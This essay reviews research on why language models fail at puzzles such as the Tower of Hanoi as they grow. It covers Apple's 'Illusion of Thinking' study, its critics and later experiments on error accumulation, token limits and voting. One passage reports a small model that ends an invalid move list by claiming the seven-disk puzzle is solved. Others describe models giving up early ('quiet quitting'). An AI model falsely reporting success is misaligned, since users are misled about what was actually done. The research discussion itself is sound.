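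Taking the board away has a mixed effect. Noyes and Garland (2003), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi*, found that people who solved the puzzle in their heads were the most efficient but took longer. Fansher, Shah and Hélie (2022), in *The effect of mode of presentation on Tower of Hanoi problem solving*, followed this up with two larger experiments, one on students and one on people recruited online. Participants had 15 minutes for a four-disk puzzle and then 15 minutes for a five-disk one. Some saw the disks move on a screen, while others had only a fixed picture and had to imagine the moves.

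| | Finished five disks, on screen | Finished five disks, imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Students (129 analysed) | 93% | 63% |
| Online participants (371 analysed) | 87% | 55% |

Among those who finished five disks, people who imagined the moves without a screen needed fewer moves. Fansher and colleagues take this as a sign of better strategy, since people who may lose track of the disks have more reason to avoid trial and error. But the comparison leaves out everyone who failed, and more people failed without a screen. Fansher and colleagues reply that most unfinished attempts contained few moves, so these people were not moving disks mindlessly. But slow solvers who ran out of time would also have made few moves.

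The 15-minute time limit probably explains part of the difference in completion. In the online experiment, people averaged 14 seconds between moves when they imagined the five-disk puzzle and about five seconds when they worked on screen. At those speeds, they had time for about 64 imagined moves or 170 on screen. The shortest solution takes 31 moves, so people who imagined the puzzle could make far fewer extra moves and still finish.

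People working on the imagined puzzle also had some support, because they learned at once when a move was illegal and could ask to see the current position. The students asked to see it about twice on the five-disk puzzle, and the online participants about 15 times.

### A model that writes a list of moves

None of these experiments involved a language model, so applying them to one is only an analogy. Shojaee and colleagues stated all the rules of the Tower of Hanoi in their prompt, including the rule that only the top disk of a stack can be moved, which real disks enforce physically. The model answered with a bare list of moves, which a program checked only afterwards. This resembles Zhang and Norman's oranges version more than their coffee cups version, because a model can write down an illegal move as easily as a legal one.

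*BeyondBench* (2025) describes an example in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, tried to solve a seven-disk puzzle without a separate thinking phase. At move 23, the model put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. Its output continued for 40 more moves and ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. Move 23 looked like any other move on the page, whereas with real disks the model would have had to set a large disk on a visibly smaller one.

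Unlike Fansher and colleagues' participants, a model has its own earlier text as a record. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input window as the only memory that a model of the usual design can write to while it runs. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that only the tokens persist from one step to the next, since the model can recompute everything else from them. The prompt also stays in the window, so the rules are more like a card on the table than something the model has to memorise.

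How useful the record is depends on what the model writes. A bare list of moves contains the state, because each disk is wherever its latest move put it, or on the starting peg if it has not moved. But that latest move may be hundreds of entries back. In the shortest ten-disk solution, for example, disk 8 moves only once every 256 moves. A model could instead write out the whole arrangement after every move, which would work more like a board but use many more tokens.

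Even a full record would not enforce the rules. According to the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), written reasoning mainly enriches the record of the state and does not directly constrain how the model updates it. If the model writes down a wrong arrangement, later moves may build on the mistake. Written reasoning can also serve as extra computation, which *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) distinguishes from its use as memory and measures separately. A model might therefore benefit from writing out the board because it has to work out each new state, even if it seldom looks back at the old ones.

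Experimenters can test the analogy by giving models what the bare list lacks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) blocked illegal moves and showed the state after each move. This did not delay the collapse of the two models they tested. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) supplied lists of valid moves for a sliding-tile puzzle.

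## What the 2025 puzzle experiments and their repeats found

Shojaee and colleagues reported the collapse in June 2025, and Su and colleagues could not delay it by blocking illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues have since revised their study. In the third version, they respond to critics and leave out some of the puzzles the critics objected to, namely towers of more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They still report their main result.

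### Why puzzles and not mathematics

Researchers often test reasoning models on mathematics problems with known answers. Shojaee and colleagues objected that the problems may be in a model's training data, which they call contamination, and that an experimenter cannot make a competition problem slightly harder while keeping everything else the same.

"The Illusion of Thinking" illustrated the trouble with standard math benchmarks by comparing pairs of closely related models, one of which thinks before it answers. Both models in a pair got the same total number of tokens, and a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. Thinking made little difference on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. The thinking models were ahead on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and further ahead on the 2025 one. The gap may have widened because thinking helps more on harder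 problems, or because the 2025 problems were newer and the models were less likely to have seen them. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while the models scored lower, which suggests the 2025 problems may not have been harder, but the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

With a puzzle, the experimenter can set the puzzle's size, N, state all the rules in the prompt and check every move with a program. But contamination remains a problem. Shojaee and colleagues themselves think the models' training data probably include standard programs for solving these puzzles.

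### The four puzzles

| Puzzle | What N counts | Solution length | Where models fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^N − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | Grows roughly in line with N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with N | By 30 blocks |

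In Checker Jumping, N red checkers start at the left of a row and N blue checkers at the right, with one empty space between them. The two colours have to change places. Red moves only to the right and blue only to the left. A checker can slide into the empty space next to it, or jump over one checker of the other colour into the empty space. With one checker of each colour, the puzzle takes three moves, going from R _ B to _ R B, then B R _, then B _ R.

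The formula in the table comes from counting the places the checkers advance. Each of the 2N checkers has to advance N + 1 places, so together they advance 2N(N + 1). Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps. Each jump covers two places in one move, so the total is 2N(N + 1) − N^2 moves, or (N + 1)^2 − 1. Every solution has this length, because no checker can go back.

For the same reason, a mistake can be impossible to undo. Suppose a solver starts from R R _ B B, slides the inner red checker to the right and then slides the outer one up behind it. Both moves are legal, but the row is now _ R R B B and no checker can move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver can always undo a move.

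Blocks World starts with two stacks of blocks in alphabetical order. The goal is a single stack that alternates blocks from the two, so the solver has to take both stacks apart. In River Crossing, the boat holds two people when there are up to three pairs, and three people when there are more pairs.

### From easy puzzles to collapse

Shojaee and colleagues mainly tested two pairs of models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched on or off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check each move against the rules.

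The results depended on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models scored higher. On large ones, both kinds scored about zero.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking solved nearly every five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. A score based on exactly 25 answers would be a multiple of 4%, and 18.2% isn't, so the number of answers behind each score must have varied. Shojaee and colleagues did filter out answers that ignored the requested format.

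The researchers also extracted the move lists that Claude wrote while thinking. On small puzzles, it often found a correct list early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it mostly wrote wrong lists before correct ones. With eight or more disks, almost none of the lists in its thinking were correct, so its failures there were not caused by errors in copying a correct solution into the final answer.

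### Where the first mistake comes

One illegal move fails a whole answer, so the score does not show how far a model got. Shojaee and colleagues also recorded the first wrong move. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking usually went wrong around move 40 or 50 with 8 disks. With 10 disks it got past move 100, but with 12 it failed before move 50. In River Crossing with three pairs, it went wrong as early as move 4.

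The Hanoi figures are odd, given that the shortest solutions for 8, 10 and 12 disks all begin with the same 255 moves. To move 12 disks to the right peg, the solver must first move 11 to the middle peg, which starts with moving 10 to the right peg. The 12-disk solution therefore begins with the whole 10-disk solution, which in turn begins with the whole 8-disk solution. If Claude was following the shortest solution, it wrote moves correctly in the 10-disk puzzle that it got wrong in the other two.

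Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models apply a strategy inconsistently from one puzzle size to another. The moves are the same, so they can't explain the difference. Chance might explain part of it, because the reasoning models' first mistakes were widely scattered. An early failure at one size and a late one at another therefore don't establish a pattern.

### Putting the algorithm in the prompt

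If a model fails because it cannot work out how to solve a large puzzle, giving it a method should help. Shojaee and colleagues added to the prompt a step-by-step procedure that solves a Tower of Hanoi of any size. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This surprised the researchers, because following a procedure should take much less computation than finding one.

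The prompt may have given the models nothing new because they already knew the procedure. To address this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found no meaningful gain.

But the Checker Jumping procedure helps much less than the Hanoi one. It goes through the row, tries each checker's possible slides and jumps, and backs up whenever it gets stuck. A computer program can solve the puzzle this way, but the procedure never identifies the right move, so a model that follows it still has to search and to write out how it backs up from dead ends like the one above. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that models have trouble carrying out a known plan, because the Checker Jumping result could also reflect trouble finding one.

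Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the optimal strategy for both puzzles and split the work into separate requests. In the simplest version, each request contained only the current state and asked for one move and the state after it. OpenAI's o4-mini still failed at Checker Jumping with more than 11 checkers of each colour, because nothing corrected a wrong move once the model had made it.

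Their improved method samples several independent answers at each step and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current state and from the one before it, and the method chooses the move by a vote among these longer attempts. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves. GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 of each colour, which take 323 moves.

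These scores are not comparable with Apple's, because a program kept track of the state and counted the votes. But they show that models given a usable strategy and a way to catch mistakes can complete hundreds of moves of a puzzle on which Apple's models failed at about 24.

### What Shojaee and colleagues conclude and concede

Shojaee and colleagues write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They reject the explanations that the models failed because they ran out of output space or because of random sampling, and they defend their decision not to let the models use tools.

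The results also show why Shojaee and colleagues compare sizes only within one type of puzzle. Some models solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that take about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that take 11, so the number of moves does not determine which puzzle is harder for a model. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and so rarely appeared in the models' training data.

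They did not examine the training data, so this explanation is a guess. If it is right, it also complicates comparisons between different sizes of the same puzzle. Written-out solutions for three disks are probably much more common than solutions for ten, so the amount of relevant training data may change along with N.

### Less thinking on harder puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues measured effort by the number of tokens a model wrote while thinking. The models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smallest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

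Estermann and Wattenhofer (2025) had reported this in o3-mini a few months earlier, in *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity*. They used Tents, a logic puzzle in which the solver places tents next to trees on a grid. o3-mini's effort peaked at grids of about 100 cells and then fell, and no model solved a grid larger than that. DeepSeek-R1 and the two other models they tested did not show the same drop.

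*RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, found falling effort in a task that needs only a one-word answer. The model receives a grammar, a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and has to decide whether the rules can produce a particular string. In a small example, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F, while C, D, E and F become t43, t51, t66 and t72. These rules produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The full test uses grammars with hundreds of rules and strings of up to 50 symbols.

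Guessing is right half the time. The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4%, and all eight fell to about chance on the largest grammars. With standard methods, the work grows with the cube of the string's length, so doubling the length takes about eight times the work. The OpenAI models' output, however, peaked early, at about a tenth of the token limit, and then shrank.

Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 read the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models and sort it into attempts to apply the rules and guesses based on things like the string's length. The models began guessing at about the string length where their output was longest. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but the length of their output rose and fell in the same way, so Petty and colleagues infer that they also began to guess. They call this switch to guessing "quiet quitting". The inference is plausible,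 though a similar curve could have another cause.

The length of the answer cannot explain this drop, because the answer is always yes or no. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, a model might cut its thinking short because the move list is too long to write out several times.

But models do not always use fewer tokens when their accuracy falls. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of grid puzzle, including Tents, at four levels of difficulty, with 105 puzzles at each level. The table gives the share solved, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

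| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% (4,154) | 69.5% (10,180) | 58.1% (17,274) | 5.7% (19,862) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 69.5% (10,257) | 44.8% (19,033) | 21.0% (23,104) | 0% (23,609) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% (7,695) | 53.3% (20,633) | 44.8% (27,038) | 0% (36,787) |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% (10,602) | 56.2% (29,714) | 41.0% (43,751) | 1.0% (61,307) |

At the hardest level, GPT-5 solved six puzzles, Kimi K2 solved one and the other two models solved none. All four still wrote more than at the level below, though Qwen's output barely grew. Because the results cover only four levels and are averaged over 21 kinds of puzzle, a drop in output on some puzzles could go unnoticed. Even so, these models usually kept working on puzzles they could not solve. Berdoz and colleagues also analysed the written reasoning behind solved puzzles and found that checking tended to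 make up a larger share of longer reasoning.

Some models stop early because they predict that they will run out of space. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks. A panel of language models read the reasoning and flagged statements such as "exceeds my capacity", so that the researchers could separate failures in which a model stopped early from those in which it attempted the puzzle and answered incorrectly.

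| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are the reasoning models Apple studied most closely. On the hardest puzzles, both gave up nearly every time, so many of their failures on large puzzles may be weak evidence of whether they could have produced the moves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model from the same company as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom gave up, and when it failed, it had usually tried to solve the puzzle.

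But giving up does not fully explain why thinking gets shorter. Among wrong answers, those with statements of concern about length used more tokens than those without. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also gave up most often in this experiment but showed the smallest drop in effort in Apple's. Igbinedion and colleagues reduced the frequency of these statements by more than half by further training a model on correct solutions whose reasoning contained none.

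### Results with newer models

Newer models also fail as these puzzles grow, but not all at the same point. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including three of Apple's four. Success fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4 of their difficulty scale.

In the Tower of Hanoi, all six models solved levels 1 and 2, and the weaker ones began to fail at level 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still did well at level 4. GPT-5 Pro failed at that level, although it was the best model overall and answered about 80% correctly across all the puzzles. In Checker Jumping, several models failed at level 2 and all of them failed by level 5 or 6, with GPT-5 Pro failing last. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro did much better than the other four models.

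So a model's rank depends on the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues had similarly found that success on one puzzle did not carry over to another. Utsho and colleagues report levels instead of numbers of disks, so their results do not show how many more disks the newer models can handle. They also kept the token limit the same at every level, so some failures at the higher levels could be answers cut off by the limit.

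*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a variant of the Hanoi test that keeps the puzzle at ten disks and asks for only the first part of the move list, making that part longer step by step. The variant also numbers the disks in random order so that a model cannot recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the list grew. Since the number of disks was fixed, the collapse in this experiment came with the number of moves. The paper attributes it to small random errors that add up.

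The newest model in any of these experiments is GPT-5.2, which Pushkin and Abbé ran at a low reasoning setting in work published in March 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released stronger models since then. It is not yet known how many disks those models can handle in a single answer without tools. The limit of seven or eight disks was found in models from early 2025.

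## Whether a larger puzzle demands more reasoning

Going from seven disks to eight adds 128 moves to the shortest solution of the Tower of Hanoi. Whether it also requires more reasoning depends on how the solver finds each move. It does if the solver has to explore more possibilities before every move, but a solver who only repeats the same simple step more often mainly needs to avoid slips.

A larger N can affect four things:

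- **Solution length:** how many moves the shortest solution takes.
- **Choices:** how many moves are possible at each point.
- **Work per move:** how much the solver has to examine to choose a move.
- **Memory:** how many things the solver has to keep track of.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues, 2026) analyses Apple's four puzzles in much this way, and the table draws on that analysis.

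| Puzzle | Solution length | Possible moves at one point | Work of choosing a move | Things to track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 2 or 3 | Very little for a solver who knows the rule below | N disks |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)^2 − 1 | At most 4 | Avoiding dead ends | 2N + 1 squares |
| River Crossing | 11 for three pairs | Up to 21 for three pairs, 175 for five | Checking that everyone on both banks is safe | 2N people and the boat |
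| Blocks World | Roughly proportional to N | At most 6 with three stacks | Not burying a block that the solver needs soon | N blocks |

Memory grows with N in all four puzzles, but only River Crossing gives the solver more moves to choose from.

### A rule for every move in the Tower of Hanoi

A short rule solves the Tower of Hanoi. Disk 1, the smallest, moves on every other move, starting with the first. It cycles from left to middle to right and back to left if the number of disks is even, and in the opposite direction if the number is odd. Each move in between is the only legal one that leaves disk 1 where it is.

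Only one legal move doesn't involve disk 1. No disk can land on disk 1, so the move must be between the other two pegs, and only the smaller of their top disks can move onto the other. In the three-disk solution, disk 1 goes to the right, middle, left and right pegs on moves 1, 3, 5 and 7, and moves 2, 4 and 6 are each the only legal move of another disk.

Whether the puzzle has three disks or 20, a solver who follows this rule has to remember whether disk 1 has just moved and, if it has, compare two disks. Discovering the rule takes reasoning, but a solver who has worked it out for three and four disks doesn't need to discover anything more to solve the puzzle with ten.

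A larger tower still adds some work besides the extra moves. The solver has to track more disks, and a language model that reads their positions as text has to find the top disks in a longer list. Mannem and colleagues count this as work that grows with N, but it involves looking things up, not searching for a solution.

### Puzzles that need more looking ahead

In River Crossing with three pairs and a boat for two, the solver can load the boat in 21 ways at the start, six with one person and 15 with two. Nine of these are legal, and each carries one actor, two actors, or an actor with their own agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are 175 ways to load the boat, and the solver has more people to check after each crossing.

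Even so, a larger N doesn't always mean a longer solution. Three pairs need 11 crossings, but four can cross in nine because their boat holds three people instead of two. To do this, three actors go over and one comes back. Two agents join their actors, and one of these pairs returns. Three agents cross and one actor comes back. Three actors cross, one returns, and the last two go over together.

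Blocks World offers few choices, but a careless one can add moves later. In Apple's four-block puzzle, B stands on A, D stands on C, and a third stack is empty. The solver has to build a single stack where A now stands, with D at the bottom, then B, C and A. This takes seven moves if the solver starts by moving B onto D, A to the empty stack, and then B onto A. The more obvious start, moving B and then A to the empty stack, leads to an eight-move solution because it buries B under A just before the solver needs B.

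### Lawsen's comparison and Apple's reply

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment on the Apple study, argues that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty because it confuses carrying out moves with solving a problem. Lawsen compares two of the puzzles:

| | Tower of Hanoi | Blocks World |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in the solution | 2^N − 1 | O(N) |
| Branching factor (choices per move) | 1 | O(N^2) |
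| Computing work | O(1) for each move | Linear for a near-shortest solution, NP-hard for the shortest |

O(1) means an amount that doesn't grow with N, O(N) means one that grows at most in proportion to N, and O(N^2) means one that grows at most in proportion to N squared. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Lawsen thinks this explains why models can write over 100 correct Hanoi moves but struggle with shorter planning problems.

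The table is right about the Tower of Hanoi but exaggerates the contrast with Blocks World. The branching factor of 1 for the Tower of Hanoi counts only the move that the rule picks, while the figure for Blocks World counts every legal move. The Blocks World figure also assumes room for many stacks, but Apple's puzzle has three, which allow at most six moves whatever N is. The NP-hardness applies to finding the shortest solution, and Apple's checker accepts longer ones. Lawsen answers that the prompt asked for the minimum sequence, so a model might reasonably have looked for it. The third version of Apple's study dropped the word "minimum" from the prompt.

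Shojaee and colleagues object that comparisons of computational complexity are asymptotic. Such comparisons describe how difficulty grows as N becomes very large, and reveal little about the small puzzles on which models fail. Their example is River Crossing, which is not in Lawsen's table. It has more choices per move than the Tower of Hanoi, but they point out that an 11-move solution for three pairs lies in a far smaller search space than a 255-move solution for eight disks.

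The size of the search cannot explain why models fail at River Crossing with three pairs. Three pairs and a boat can be arranged on two banks in 2^7 = 128 ways, and only 44 of these keep every actor safe. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks has 3^8 = 6,561 states. But this larger count doesn't show that the eight-disk puzzle demands a lot of search, because a solver can use a rule that gives each move without looking through the states.

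### Search depends on the formulation

Even for a computer program, the amount of search depends on how the programmer describes the puzzle. The computer scientist Saul Amarel showed this in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning About Actions* (1968) by repeatedly reformulating the missionaries and cannibals puzzle so that a program had less and less to search.

Suppose three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat for two. There are 128 possible arrangements if a program tracks each person by name, as in the actors' puzzle, but only 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 if it records just the boat's position and the number of missionaries and cannibals on the left bank.

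Amarel also used a symmetry in time. The boat can undo any crossing, and the goal is the starting position with the banks swapped. The shortest solution has 11 crossings, but a program needs to search for only the first five. The sixth turns the resulting position into its mirror image, and the last five then undo the first five in reverse order, with the banks swapped.

All these formulations have the same number of people, rules and solution length. N therefore doesn't determine how much search a solver has to do, even when the solver is a program that can easily store the rules.

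### How small errors add up

A model can fail on a long solution even if no move is harder than any other. Suppose it writes each move correctly with probability p, regardless of the earlier moves. The shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, so the chance of getting them all right is p^(2^N − 1).

| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
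| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | Below 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

If the model gets each move right with probability p = 0.999 at every puzzle size, its accuracy on the whole puzzle falls from 77% with eight disks to 2% with twelve. The fall looks sudden because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the model has to halve its error rate per move to do equally well with one more disk. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens, so one wrong move in a thousand corresponds to roughly one wrong token in ten thousand.

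DeepSeek-R1's results fit this model well. Its score of 18.2% with eight disks implies a p of about 0.993. With nine disks, the same p gives 3%, or less than one expected success in 25 answers. A steady error rate therefore predicts R1's collapse at nine disks without any change in how well R1 reasons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results don't fit a constant chance p of getting each move right. With thinking switched on, it solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight disks. Even if "nearly all" means only 90%, a constant p would give 42% with eight disks. A constant p would also put the first mistake at move 1/(1 − p) on average, however many disks there were. With eight disks, a typical first mistake around move 40 or 50 suggests a p of about 0.98, but at that p Claude would have failed about half of the five-disk puzzles. Its first mistakes also came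 later with ten disks than with eight or twelve, which no single p can explain.

Claude's error rate must therefore have depended on the size of the puzzle, even on identical opening moves. Igbinedion and colleagues observed that Claude tends to give up on long solutions, which may partly explain this. A model that gives up on working through a puzzle may write its moves less carefully or stop before the end.

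Some failures have little to do with length. Mannem and colleagues trained a small model with 60 million parameters on puzzles of sizes 1 to 7. It then solved 81% of Blocks World puzzles with eight to ten blocks, but failed every Tower of Hanoi test puzzle with more than one disk, even those with two disks, which take only three moves. There were 42 Hanoi puzzles of the training sizes, compared with 549 in Blocks World, so the model also had much less to learn from in Hanoi.

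### Taking the randomness out

A language model usually picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the likeliest token. Some critics suggested that random sampling caused the collapse, since a longer list gives a model more chances to pick a wrong token by chance.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether sampling causes the collapse by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero instead of their usual setting of 1. The model still collapsed on all four puzzles, and on two of them it did so at a smaller size. It failed Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with sampling, and Blocks World with four blocks, where it had scored 44.1%. The researchers conclude that sampling is not the main cause.

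That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that errors accumulate. The probability p covers mistakes of every kind, and a model's most likely token can itself be wrong. When it is, sampling may help by occasionally picking the right one.

The runs are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model at temperature zero should give the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, and Apple's prompt has only one version of the eight-disk puzzle. The failure at eight disks is therefore one wrong answer from a model that was wrong about four times in five anyway.

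The Blocks World score is more informative about the difficulty of single moves. R1's score of 44.1% on a seven-move solution implies a p of about 0.89, far below its 0.993 in the Tower of Hanoi. This fits Lawsen's view that a Blocks World move is harder to choose, although the estimate assumes that R1 was attempting the shortest solution.

### Carrying out a plan without having to find one

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On every turn, the model read a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for −30, the total after those two words would be −18.

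All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when they had to answer without thinking first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The accuracy on each turn, p, also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that all were correct or a chosen share were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Much larger models stayed accurate over a long, correct history, but wrong answers still lowered their accuracy. Earlier mistakes did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking enabled.

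The effect of earlier mistakes probably explains little of the collapse Apple reported. A move list fails at its first wrong move, so later mistakes cannot lower the score. Earlier mistakes could matter only if a model made them in its thinking and they led to mistakes in its final answer. The decline that occurs even when all previous steps are correct is more relevant, because it could make the first mistake happen sooner.

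Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in one response. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. An 11-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 2,047 moves, but the two tasks are not equally demanding. A model can add numbers in any order or in groups, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, whereas each Hanoi move depends on where earlier moves left the disks.

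Sinha and colleagues argue that the models Apple tested knew the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, but made mistakes in carrying it out. The correct moves are weaker evidence that the models knew the plan than they seem. The first 31 moves of the eight-disk solution are a complete five-disk solution with the target and spare pegs swapped. A model that goes wrong at move 40 has written little more than the solution to a puzzle it could already solve, and it may have been repeating a familiar pattern.

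### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab had GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning language model, solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each request, they gave the model the rule about disk 1, the positions of all the disks and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting positions. A program then put those positions into the next request.

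The program repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning was more often confused in them. If wrong answers are independent and each answer has a probability p of being right, the vote picks the wrong move with a probability of about ((1 − p)/p)^3, even if all the wrong answers agree. For p = 0.999, that is about one in a billion. Without voting, the chance of getting every move right at the same p would be less than one in 10^455.

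Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong in towers of different heights. This is the most direct test of whether adding disks makes the Tower of Hanoi harder to reason about. When the models had the rule and the current positions, their error rate stayed nearly the same as the towers grew taller.

The prompt supplied the rule, so the experiment does not show that the model could have found it. The experiment also does not show that the model could have kept track of the disks over a long response. A few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one of them took 18 votes to settle.

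Hard steps of this kind matter more in Checker Jumping than in the Tower of Hanoi. When Pushkin and Abbé gave o4-mini the strategy and asked for one step at a time, it got no step of the Tower of Hanoi wrong in more than 8% of attempts, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few steps wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also got some steps wrong that often with 15 of each colour. Voting cannot fix a step when most answers make the same mistake, and a single p for every step describes these results poorly.

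Different models had trouble with different steps, so the puzzle's structure cannot be the only cause. The models usually chose a correct move, and their main problem was writing down the new row correctly. In a long run of checkers of the same colour, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one.

A larger N made these steps harder because it lengthened the run of identical letters that the model had to copy. o4-mini made mistakes less often in the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, and most of them were wrong choices of move. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers might make the rows easier to copy, but they have not tested it. Numbering them would not change N, the rules or the solution length.

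## Whether a wrong answer shows failed reasoning

In Apple's experiments, a score of zero means that none of a model's move lists passed the checker. The model may have been unable to work out the moves, but there are other possible explanations. The list may be too long for the output limit, or the model may give up before writing it. The puzzle may have no solution. The model may also be able to give the answer in a form the checker doesn't accept, such as a computer program.

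Lawsen's comment on the Apple study raises all four possibilities, but after it had spread widely online, Lawsen explained that it was a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire", and the technology news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen said the comment was full of errors. The first version, dated 10 June 2025, lists "C. Opus" of Anthropic, meaning the language model Claude Opus 4, as first author. The second version names Lawsen as the author and has a note on Claude's share of the writing.

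The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismisses the comment as an error-ridden joke and holds that Apple's result stands, but Kellogg thinks the comment describes real problems. Other critics seriously made several of the same objections, so the objections need checking regardless of who wrote the comment or why.

### Lists that do not fit

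In Apple's format, the entry [3, 0, 2] means moving disk 3 from the left peg to the right one. The table shows how many tokens a full list of moves needs if each entry takes eight or ten tokens. The last column comes from a formula in the first version of Lawsen's paper.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens, at 8 a move | Tokens, at 10 a move | Tokens, by Lawsen's first formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 504 | 630 | 19,845 |
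| 7 | 127 | 1,016 | 1,270 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 | 5.2 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 | 84 million |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 | 335 million |

Most of the models Apple tested could write up to 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens a move, the full list of moves for 12 disks fits within that limit, but the list for 13 doesn't. The prompt also asked for complete lists during thinking, so a model that wrote its list once while thinking and again in its answer would run out of tokens at 12 disks. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a model could write the eight-disk list 25 times within the limit.

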